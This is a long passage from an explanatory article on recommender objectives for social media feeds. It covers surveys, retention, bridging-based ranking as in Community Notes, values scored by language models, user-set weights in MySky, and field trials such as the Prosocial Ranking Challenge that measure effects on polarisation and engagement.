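Because of this sensitivity, a company can pick the question that produces the ranking it already wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. The company may have been right about the posts, but a survey chosen this way presents a decision its staff had already made as the judgment of its users.

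Surveys have nonetheless produced useful changes. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Negative feedback can also help, even though Facebook users press negative buttons about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A model that predicted dislikes from signals such as the "X" in a post's corner reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10% and raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3%.

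### Long-term user value

Someone can find every post in a feed worthwhile and still regret spending the evening on it. Long-term user value is the benefit a person gets from a feed over months or years. Nobody can observe that benefit when a post is scored, so designers look for something they can measure now that predicts it.

The usual stand-in is retention, or whether people keep coming back. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes how Meta built a ranking signal from it. Immediately after a video, the researchers asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicted whether a user would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left it at 78%.

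Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict the probability p of a positive answer for any user and video, and adjusted the ranking score like this:

- if p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α
- if p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p), so the penalty grows as the prediction gets worse
- otherwise, leave the score alone

The middle band keeps uncertain predictions from changing the order. In a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the prevalence of reported content by 1.36 points. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03 points, with a margin of error almost as large. Bakhshi and colleagues say that a test this short does not establish a long-term benefit to users.

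A longer test of the same signal would not settle the matter either. Someone who cannot stop opening an app will truthfully say she is very likely to return, and then she will return. Retention, like clicking, is behaviour, and it rises with habit as well as satisfaction. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly urges designers not to assume that engagement, even over the long term, is a suitable proxy for value.

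A service with a definite purpose can measure more directly whether users got what they came for. The dating app Hinge, for example, asks users whether they met and how the date went. A general social feed has no equivalent measure, because people open it for news, gossip, work and company, often in a single visit.

Measuring well-being directly would avoid relying on a proxy, but ranking changes typically shift broad well-being measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. By the standard calculation, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes more than 6,000 survey answers in each group, and detecting 0.01 takes more than 150,000. Collecting that many might be practical for one test of one change, but not for tuning dozens of weights. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found that six months of ranking for "meaningful social interactions" made no difference to general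 well-being.

Companies can check their proxies against a long-term holdout, a group of users who do not receive a change for a year or more. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter, and small platforms have few users to spare. Short tests also exaggerate a change's benefit. A team that launches the best of fifty variants has probably picked one that was lucky as well as good, so the measured benefit will tend to shrink later. Engineers can correct for this by choosing the winner on one half of the data and measuring its effect on the other half.

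### What users say they want to see

Stated preference is the most direct objective, but the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from it was less hostile mainly because it left out posts from the other political side and posts hostile to the reader's own side.

Reading the calmer feed instead of the engagement-ranked one did not measurably change how participants felt about their own side or their opponents. Its one-sidedness may have offset the benefit of lower hostility, but the study was not designed to separate the two effects.

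Ranking by stated preference has had mixed effects on how much content people see from their own group. In earlier Facebook research discussed by Milli and colleagues, it reduced the amount of content from people's own race or religion. On Twitter, it increased the amount from their own political side. The Facebook result supports an assumption often made by advocates of stated preference, that bias towards one's own group is a reflex people would correct if they thought for a moment. But Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour political allies deliberately. If so, a system that perfectly inferred users' considered preferences might still show them mostly their own side. Alternatively, people might welcome respectful posts from opponents, but the small pool of posts in the study contained hardly any.

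### Bridging

A user who wants to read only her own side may be satisfied with a feed that worsens relations between the two sides. Bridging-based ranking makes those relations part of the objective by favouring posts that people on opposing sides both approve of.

The best-known working example is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts. Volunteers write notes, other volunteers rate how helpful they are, and X looks for notes with support from people who usually disagree. Its core model predicts each rating as

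rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The user intercept iᵤ is high for a volunteer who rates generously and low for a harsh one. The user factor fᵤ places the volunteer on a scale, and the note factor fₙ measures how strongly a note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept iₙ is the approval that the other terms do not explain.

The system estimates all these numbers together to fit the recorded ratings as closely as possible. Volunteers who tend to like the same notes get similar factors, so if politics divides them, the scale runs from left to right even though nobody enters their politics.

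A made-up example shows why X ranks notes by their intercept and not by their average rating. The overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and raters have a factor of −1 if they are on the left and +1 if they are on the right. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of a partisan note, the model gives it a factor of −0.4 and an intercept of 0, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If 80% of each side approves of a second note, the model gives it a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.3.

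Now suppose that 90 of every 100 raters are on the left. The partisan note has the higher average, 0.82 against 0.80, because most of the raters share its politics. Its intercept is still 0, because the product fᵤ × fₙ accounts for all the approval that comes from raters' political side. Ranking by the intercept therefore puts the other note first. In 2022 Twitter's researchers found that notes selected for cross-party support were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

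Ordinary posts don't come with helpfulness ratings, but a feed can apply the same idea to likes or survey answers. A simple version multiplies the approval rates of two political groups. Using invented rates for the three posts:

| Post | Approval, group 1 | Approval, group 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, insulting political post | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B, friend's news | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C, explainer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

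If nine in ten readers belonged to group 1, a plain average would rank A first, with 0.545 against 0.49 for C. The product ranks A last whatever the mix of readers. Enthusiasm from one group can always make up for dislike from the other in a weighted sum, but often cannot in a product. Even if everyone in group 1 approved of A, its product score would be only 0.05.

Some evidence suggests that cross-party approval also indicates quality. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be much better than those with support from one side, with less bullying and more respectful language. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, shows posts more widely if people who previously disagreed with each other rate them highly.

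However, agreement between two groups is not the same as truth or importance. If one side rejects an accurate report because it is embarrassing, the report gets a low bridging score. A post about discrimination against a small minority may matter a great deal to that minority but divide everyone else. The model also needs readers from both sides before it can score a post, so it starts with little evidence about new posts and specialist subjects. A single scale captures only one division, so posts that unite left and right may still split old from young, or one ethnic group from another.

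Bridging also handles B poorly, because hardly any strangers would rate a friend's news, even though it may be the reason the user opened the app. Bridging suits material that reaches different groups, such as political posts and comments on news stories, and it works better as one term in a value model than as the whole model.

### Chosen social values

Designers can also name the value they care about and score posts for it. This used to require thousands of human labels for every new value, but language models can now score posts directly from a written definition.

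*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to rank posts using an existing political science measure of anti-democratic attitudes. The measure has eight parts, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of politicised facts. The researchers turned each part into instructions for scoring posts, had people apply them, and then gave equivalent instructions to GPT-4. The model scores how strongly a post promotes each of the eight attitudes, and the sum determines how far the post drops in the ranking.

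GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human coders' scores, far above the 0.2 typical of predicted survey answers, but describing a post is much easier than predicting what a particular stranger will think of it. In experiments with prepared political feeds, ranking high-scoring posts lower reduced hostility towards the other party.

One value is a narrow basis for a whole feed. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the 19 values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as caring and tolerance support each other and opposites such as caring and dominance tend to conflict. GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings.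 With a weight of 1 on caring, −1 on dominance and 0 on the rest, a post rated 5 for caring and 2 for dominance scores 3.

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a broad library of 78 values. They collected 145 values from six published lists, discarded those that a model could not judge from a single post, and merged those that usually occurred together. Their browser extension fetches about 70 posts from the user's X feed, has GPT-4o-mini rate each one from 0 to 2 on the values the user has selected, and reorders them in five to ten seconds. On a sample of 12 values, 81% of the model's ratings matched human judgments about whether a value was present.

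Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 X users two versions of their own feed, one of them ranked by a value the user held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. Users chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised caring 90% of the time, but respect, in the sense of not upsetting people, only 47% of the time. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The change in the feed was less noticeable when people moved more sliders. Those who moved one picked out their own feed 73% of the time, and those who moved several did so 62% of the time. If everyone who could not tell was guessing, people recognised their own settings in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several.

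The library also casts doubt on what the weights measure. People choosing from only one published list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those choosing from all 78 values gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think that people with the full library could be more precise and chose "tolerance" or "compassion" instead. That is plausible, but it also means that a designer who chooses which values to list partly decides how users weight them.

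Neither system's scale can record opposition to a value. A post that attacks tolerance scores 0 for tolerance, the same as a photo of a sandwich. A user who gives tolerance more weight will raise tolerant posts but cannot push intolerant posts below unrelated ones, unless the weight on some other value does so. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the harmful attitude itself. Scoring posts one at a time also excludes any value that applies only to the feed as a whole. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop "diversity of content" for this reason.

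### Letting users set the weights

People who disagree about what a feed should reward could each choose for themselves. MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky, is the fullest attempt at this so far. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University launched it as GreenEarth and later renamed it (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). By September 2026 it had more than 60,000 daily users.

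MySky's settings panel follows the three stages of an ordinary recommender. The first group of sliders controls where posts come from. In the settings that DiResta and Kramer show, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Another slider sets how far back to look, from a few hours to a week. These sliders give users some control over candidate generation, whereas the browser extensions could only reorder posts that X's engagement ranking had already selected.

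The second group controls ranking. MySky predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on a post, and separately scores how constructive the post is. Each has a default weight of 0.5, and another slider covers politics. *MySky*, an article on the website of AT Protocol, the technology underneath Bluesky, lists what counts as constructive: reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and a genuine attempt to communicate across differences. Angry posts can qualify. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the aim is to separate conflict that helps people relate across a difference from conflict that only provokes more reactions.

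MySky's developers call scoring posts for constructiveness "bridging", but it works differently from Community Notes, which infers common ground from who approved of a note. A constructiveness score is based on the character of the post itself, so it can be used on a post nobody has rated yet. However, a post can score well for its respectful tone even if the other side finds it infuriating.

The last group reduces repeated authors and topics. A panel headed "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how each component affected its position. According to AT Protocol, users will soon be able to describe their ideal feed in their own words.

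A user could turn constructiveness down to zero and rebuild the engagement ranking she left, though she would at least be doing so deliberately. The larger problem is that most people never open a settings page. On most platforms at the 2024 workshop, only a few percent of users touched any ranking control beyond following accounts. Prompts and better placement can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold. Even so, according to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. MySky's users all chose to install a different feed, so they are probably more willing to adjust it than most people would be. On a mainstream platform, nearly everyone would get the designers' default weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

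### Whose values

This again raises the objection that whoever picks the objective imposes their values on everyone else. The objection applies to every method except, perhaps, sorting by time. Calling a comment "constructive" implies a view about how people ought to argue. A score for anti-democratic attitudes also reflects a value judgment, no matter how carefully political scientists defined it.

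The usual reply is that the present ranking imposes values too. DiResta and Kramer write that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place", and Jia and colleagues argue that platforms already encode values implicitly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried to measure which ones by adding up how strongly posts in people's X feeds expressed each of the 19 values, counting posts near the top more heavily. Pleasure and novelty scored highest, and values focused on the self averaged 4.1, against 1.6 for values focused on others. They did not compare this with a chronological feed, so people may just post more about pleasure than about duty. The audits that did make such a comparison are better evidence, and they found more hostility in X's ranked feed.

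The reply rebuts the claim that engagement ranking is neutral, but it does not make every replacement equally legitimate. A defender of engagement ranking can answer that the formula at least responds to each user's own behaviour, and that no one at the company has decided that polite posts are better than rude ones. A company that ranks by constructiveness has made that decision about speech. The same tool that ranks anti-democratic posts lower could also rank criticism of a government lower after one change to its instructions.

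But the defence is weaker than it sounds, because users did not choose how much each of their actions counted. When Twitter weighted a reply as heavily as 27 likes, it treated arguing under a post as a much stronger sign than enjoying it that the user wanted more. Users could not see or reverse that decision in the app, and it affected what they read at least as much as an openly labelled value would have.

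The objection is therefore strongest against hidden defaults, whatever they optimise. It applies to a company that secretly adds a constructiveness term much as it does to one that secretly raises the weight on replies. Publishing the weights and letting people change them answers most of the complaint for those who use the controls. The great majority don't, so someone still has to choose a default for them and justify it by how it affects them.

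## Testing a different ranking on real feeds

Anyone who justifies a default ranking by its effects on people needs to measure those effects while people use their own feeds. Experiments with prepared feeds give researchers more control, but participants spend only a few minutes reading posts that someone else picked. A platform can test a new ranking on real feeds with a short A/B test or a long-running holdout group. Researchers outside the company can use a browser extension that reorders the feed as it loads.

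### What each kind of test can measure

In an A/B test, engineers can change any part of the system, including candidate generation as well as scoring, on phones as well as computers. They can also include enough users to detect very small effects. But the company chooses what to measure and whether to publish the result. Outside researchers can run such a test only with the company's cooperation. Companies rarely cooperate, and later changes to the platform may make the findings obsolete, as Tucker and Allen point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

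A holdout group, which keeps the old ranking after everyone else has switched, can reveal slower effects, such as those Facebook found in its two-year comparison of feeds with and without quality terms. If the group misses every change the company makes during the test, the comparison measures the combined effect of those changes but not the effect of each one. The company also has to keep an outdated system running, and some users in the group will leave before the test ends.

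Like the Meta trial, neither method, as companies usually run it, shows what would happen if everyone's feed changed. A platform could get closer to an answer by changing the feeds of whole communities at once, so that most people who interact with each other have the same ranking.

Researchers can test a different ranking with a browser extension, and they need only the participants' permission. An extension is a small program that can alter web pages, as ad blockers do. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe how this works on X in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*. When a participant opens the site, the browser asks X's server for a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the response before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model or a smaller classifier scores them. The extension then passes the posts to the page in their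 new order.

X loads later batches in the background while the user scrolls, so the extra delay is noticeable only at the start. The delay averaged about three seconds in the team's own trial, and 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned it. The control group's posts should go through the same process and come out unchanged, because otherwise the two groups' feeds would also differ in speed.

A browser extension can record likes and viewing time and place short surveys between posts. It can easily move a post down the feed, but moving one up is harder. The extension receives only the posts that the platform's ranking has already selected, though researchers can add posts they have collected elsewhere. They can't use an extension to reorder feeds in phone apps, and their participants may not be typical users, because all of them agreed to let researchers install software that reads their feeds.

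### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest published trial of this kind tested five rankings on three platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to submit rankings that might improve relations between political groups. Expert judges selected three, and the organisers added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of the five rankings or to a control group, which kept each platform's default ranking. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election, a browser extension altered roughly the first 50 posts each time a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer.

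The organisers' own two rankings only reorder posts and comments. Uprank Bridging uses classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to score each post for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It ranks posts by the average of the six scores, B. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for undesirable qualities:

score = B − ½P − ½T

P is the average for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T is the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Suppose a moving personal story full of insults has B = 0.6, P = 0.5 and T = 0.7, and a dry explainer has B = 0.4, P = 0.1 and T = 0. The first ranking puts the story above the explainer, but the second reverses the order because the explainer scores 0.35 and the story scores 0. On average, each ranking moved a post by about 30% of the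 length of the list, or 15 places out of 50.

The three competition winners bring in posts from elsewhere:

- Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also uses posts that the user would probably disagree with from sources she usually agrees with, and the reverse.
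- Diverse Approval replaces every post about politics or social issues with one that both sides would probably value. A language model predicts, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would find a post, and both predictions must be at least 3. If less than 15% of the feed is about such issues, the ranking adds more of these posts.
- Add News inserts posts from 95 news organisations with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of the feed. Half come from moderate sources and a quarter each from the left and the right. The ranking uses embeddings to match them to subjects already in the user's feed.

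Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to the bridging method behind Community Notes. But it uses a model's predictions of what each side would think instead of ratings from real people, and nobody systematically checked those predictions.

The organisers surveyed participants at sign-up, just before the election, and again in January 2025. The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group, in standard deviations for the survey measures and in minutes per day for time. An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

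| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015* | −0.025* | −0.30* | −0.19* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016* | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 | −0.46 | −0.14* | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011* | −0.010* | +0.06* | +0.01* | −0.51 |
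| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | −0.04* | +0.19* |
| All five, as published | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |

The combined fall in affective polarisation, 0.027 standard deviations, is tiny. The measure combines people's ratings of each party's supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with how comfortable they say they are having friends from each party. People rated their own side about 40 points above the other, and the rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 points. This narrowing was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the change in the combined measure was.

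About half of the fall came from people feeling warmer towards the other side, and about half from people feeling cooler towards their own. Neither change was distinguishable from zero by itself. Designers who hope to reconcile opponents might not count people feeling cooler towards their own side as progress.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They answered questions about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's announcement, offers two possible reasons. The rankings went live without a cycle of user testing, and reading more news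 about the other side may be unpleasant. Both rankings also showed people posts from accounts they did not follow, but so did Diverse Approval, which had no clear effect on reported experience.

The trial found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for political violence, or beliefs about how far the other side supports it. People did not learn more about current events either, even with Add News. General trust in other people, a secondary measure, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

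### How strong the evidence is

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes before the trial began. Three changed, including users' experience, which got worse. Testing ten outcomes makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. If the rankings had done nothing, a difference in polarisation at least as large as the published one would occur about 2% of the time. That meets the usual 5% standard for one outcome, but not the 0.5% standard under a strict correction for ten. The decline in reported experience meets the stricter standard, so the evidence for the trial's main harm is stronger than the evidence for its main benefit.

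The estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, which the researchers take as a sign that many different designs might work. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because the researchers compared every ranking with the same control group. If polarisation happened to rise among the controls, all five rankings would seem to have reduced it.

The results for individual rankings are even less certain. With about 1,400 people in each group, an estimate had to be at least 0.033 standard deviations to count as significant. That is larger than the average effect of the five rankings, so any significant estimate is probably exaggerated. "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" may be better than the others, but the differences between the five are too small to distinguish from chance.

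Many people also dropped out. About 255,000 began the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the extension. Of these, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 answered the last survey. The organisers had hoped for as many as 12,000. They suspect that some people uninstalled the extension because they misunderstood when they would be paid. People in the ranking groups and the control group completed the later surveys at nearly the same rate, so dropout probably did not create the difference between them. But it makes the results harder to apply to ordinary users, because those who stayed may be unusually patient or keen on surveys.

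Although the trial lasted six months, participants had spent only three to four months with the new rankings when they answered the last survey. Three of the rankings started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. Even three to four months is much longer than most experiments of this kind. Stray and colleagues argue that the novelty had probably worn off, citing industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change.

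The rankings also depended on classifiers that may not measure what their names suggest. The organisers removed a "nuance" classifier because it mostly detected long comments. Budak (2026), one of the trial's designers, lists the reliance on toxicity scores among the project's difficulties in a lecture also called *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

#### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

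Stray and colleagues expect that the same rankings would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them. They give three reasons, none of which the trial tested.

Their first reason is that the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants averaged about ten minutes a day or less on the three sites on their computers, while about half reported using social media for more than an hour and a half a day. The new rankings therefore covered only a small part of what many of them read. Extending the rankings to phones could well increase the effect, but by the same logic it could also make users' experience worse.

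The researchers also expect users to influence each other. In related experiments they cite, less polarised people liked and shared less polarising material, which would make their friends' feeds calmer. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be on a platform where every feed had changed.

The third reason is that a ranking that rewards constructive posts might lead politicians and journalists, who want an audience, to write more of them. This could matter more than the other two reasons, since it would change what is available to everyone. But writers might also learn to produce posts that score well on the classifiers without being constructive.

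### Moving hostile posts up or down

A shorter trial on X produced a somewhat larger effect by concentrating on hostile political posts. This was the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that shifted affective polarisation in either direction, published in final form in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political. A language model checked each political post for the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, such as support for partisan violence. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

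The trial had two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone kept their normal feed for three days, and the treatment groups then had the altered feed for seven.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
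|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, in surveys within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, in surveys within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

All these scales run from 0 to 100. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the trial. The change in warmth was still there a day later, but the researchers did not check whether it lasted longer. They found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

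The effect appeared in both directions, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it would be for a single result. The size of the effect is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-point increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Adding 23% more hostile posts also seemed to have as large an effect as removing 91% of them, which is odd if each post has a similar influence. Wide margins of error could explain this, as could differences between the posts the extension inserted and the ones it demoted.

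Experts interviewed in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* praised the study's method but warned against generalising from it, because it covered web users who volunteered to alter their feeds during an intense election campaign. One of the experts, Walter Quattrociocchi, thinks the study helps to explain why earlier trials disagreed. In his view, changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. That would fit the null results of Meta's 2020 trial and of the feed switches on X, which did not single out hostile posts.

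### Reducing the influence of extreme accounts

A ranking can also reduce hostility by limiting the accounts that produce most of it. A team led by William Brady tested this on Bluesky, where outsiders can build complete feeds. This let the researchers choose the candidate posts as well as their order, which an extension cannot do.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third used a "diversified extremity" algorithm, which reduces the influence of politically extreme users.

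Descriptions of how the third feed worked differ. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that it involved no top-down decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users. According to the university's description, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If that is right, some of the reduction in toxicity was built into the ranking, and the trial cannot show what limiting extreme users would achieve alone.

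According to a summary of the team's paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the engagement feed after the election contained up to 79% more moral outrage and 57% more political content than the chronological one. The diversified feed had about 6–7% less intergroup, moralised and emotional content than the engagement feed, and consistently less outrage and toxicity.

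The engagement feed also changed how participants saw people in their network. After the election, they thought these people disliked the other party more, by about 4.5 points. They also underestimated how acceptable their network found toxic political posts. Brady suggests that toxic posts often get angry replies, which make the posts look less acceptable than they are. The diversified feed made these judgments more accurate but did not significantly change animosity.

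### Comparing the effects

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Time before final survey | Effect on feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, five rankings | Posts reordered, replaced or added | 3–4 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 points smaller |
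| Brady's team, extreme accounts limited | 6–7% less intergroup, moralised and emotional content than the engagement feed | 8 weeks | No significant change in animosity |

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points in the trial on X and the 0.96 points in an earlier experiment, in which people subscribed to news organisations from the other side. They take the similarity as a sign that the results are replicable. But the trial on X measured only warmth towards the other party, while the Challenge measured the gap between the two parties. If the 1.5 points split between the parties in the same proportion as the broader measure, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 points, a third of the effect on X.

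The trial on X had several advantages that could explain this. It removed nearly all of the posts most likely to cause hostility, selected people whose feeds contained politics, and measured the result the next day. The Challenge included people who rarely used X. Among participants with no recorded use of X before it began, the estimated effect on polarisation was about half as large and indistinguishable from zero. The effect may also fade over time, but no one has tested the same ranking at both one week and three months.

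Stray and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so the 1.5-point reduction they found reverses about two and a half years of that rise. This is still a small change. One-off interventions, such as conversations or quizzes, reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points, although the effect tends to wear off. The argument for changing the ranking is that a platform can apply the new ranking to everyone and keep it running.

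The Bluesky trial could not have detected effects as small as these. Brady's team designed it to find differences of about 0.2 standard deviations, seven times the Challenge's average effect on polarisation. Its null result for animosity therefore doesn't contradict the other two trials.

### Whether a less divisive feed costs engagement

The main commercial objection to these rankings is that people will use the platform less. In the Challenge, most of the rankings reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X. The researchers don't know why, but Facebook may have tuned its default ranking for viewing time more successfully than X had.

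The published averages for all five rankings may describe only the two reordering-only rankings. They match the figures for those two to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, even though Diverse Approval shifted time spent on X sharply in the opposite direction. Averaging the five separate estimates, weighted by group size, gives a decrease of 0.29 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.11 on Reddit, and an increase of 0.13 on X.

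As percentages, these changes are large enough for a company to care about. The amounts sound trivial because participants spent little time on each site on their computers. With Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, time fell by about 7% on Facebook and 12% on Reddit and rose by 16% on X. Diverse Approval cut time on X by 17%. The trial also could not show whether people who left the desktop site switched to their phones.

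Even so, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most promising of the five. It reduced polarisation without clearly harming users' experience. Total time across the three platforms barely changed, but a company that owns only Facebook would gain nothing from extra time on X.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in visits, likes, reposts or time spent when they moved hostile posts lower in the feed. But the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss, and the observed differences in reposts and likes would worry any platform if they were real. The treatment group reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%.

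After the election, participants with Brady's diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did, although they rated individual posts as slightly less enjoyable. Their engagement with toxic posts did not change significantly, partly because there was so little of it. Only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with such posts, and the most active 5% produced three quarters of that engagement. Most users might therefore hardly miss toxic posts. But the researchers built the engagement feed themselves, and a ranking that a company had refined for years would probably be harder to beat.

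Together, the trials show that a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce engagement. They don't show that a given platform could switch without losing money, because none measured advertising revenue or followed users for a year.

### A checklist for a credible trial

The weaknesses of these trials suggest what to look for in the next one:

- The researchers registered their outcomes before changing any feeds, and said which one mattered most. If a ranking has no effect and a trial tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.
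- The trial had enough users for the effect it was looking for. Detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations with a single survey takes about 21,500 answers in each group. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but testing five rankings separately multiplies it.
- Participants used the new ranking for at least three months before the main survey. A later survey, after they had returned to their old feed, would show whether the effect lasted.
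- The researchers asked users about their experience and reported the answers alongside the main result, even if they were unfavourable.
- The report gives the number of people who left at each stage, separately for each group, from installing the software to answering the last survey.

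## Using a language model as the recommender

In the trials described so far, researchers chose what each ranking should favour, and language models at most helped to score posts. A language model can also score posts by how well they match a request a user has written in her own words. Lazar and colleagues argue that recommenders that work this way could replace current ones. They base their argument on four criticisms of systems that infer what people want from their behaviour.

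### The case against learning from behaviour

Any recommender has to represent the posts, represent the user and match the two. Large platforms do all three with records of behaviour, such as views, clicks and likes. For example, they work out what a user is like by comparing her record with other people's. If a platform stopped keeping these records, its recommendations would get much worse.

Lazar and colleagues call this a dependence on mass surveillance. Privacy techniques can hide individual records, for example by adding random noise to the data or keeping it on people's phones. But the company would still learn how a whole population behaves, and people who know they are being watched may still act more cautiously.

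The same dependence on data concentrates power. More users produce more data, more data improves the recommendations, and better recommendations attract more users. A newcomer with a better idea but no data cannot easily catch up. Some reformers have proposed "middleware", ranking services from other companies that would sit between a platform and its users. Few people use such services, largely because platforms don't share their behavioural data.

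Lazar and colleagues also object to "narrow behaviourism", the practice of inferring what people want mainly from what they do. This practice confuses revealed preferences with considered ones and leaves out what people want as citizens. Someone may wish that public debate served democracy better, but no button on a feed lets her express that.

The last complaint concerns attentional agency, a person's ability to direct her attention deliberately and for reasons. A user cannot read or correct a profile made of hundreds of unlabelled numbers. She can mute keywords, or scroll differently for weeks and hope that the system adapts. People who believe that algorithms steer their opponents' attention may also blame disagreement on manipulation and trust each other less.

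None of these four complaints depends on the disputed evidence about whether engagement ranking changes political opinions or affects polarisation. A recommender could therefore resolve all four and still leave people's feeds as hostile as before, as Lazar and colleagues accept.

### What a language model could do instead

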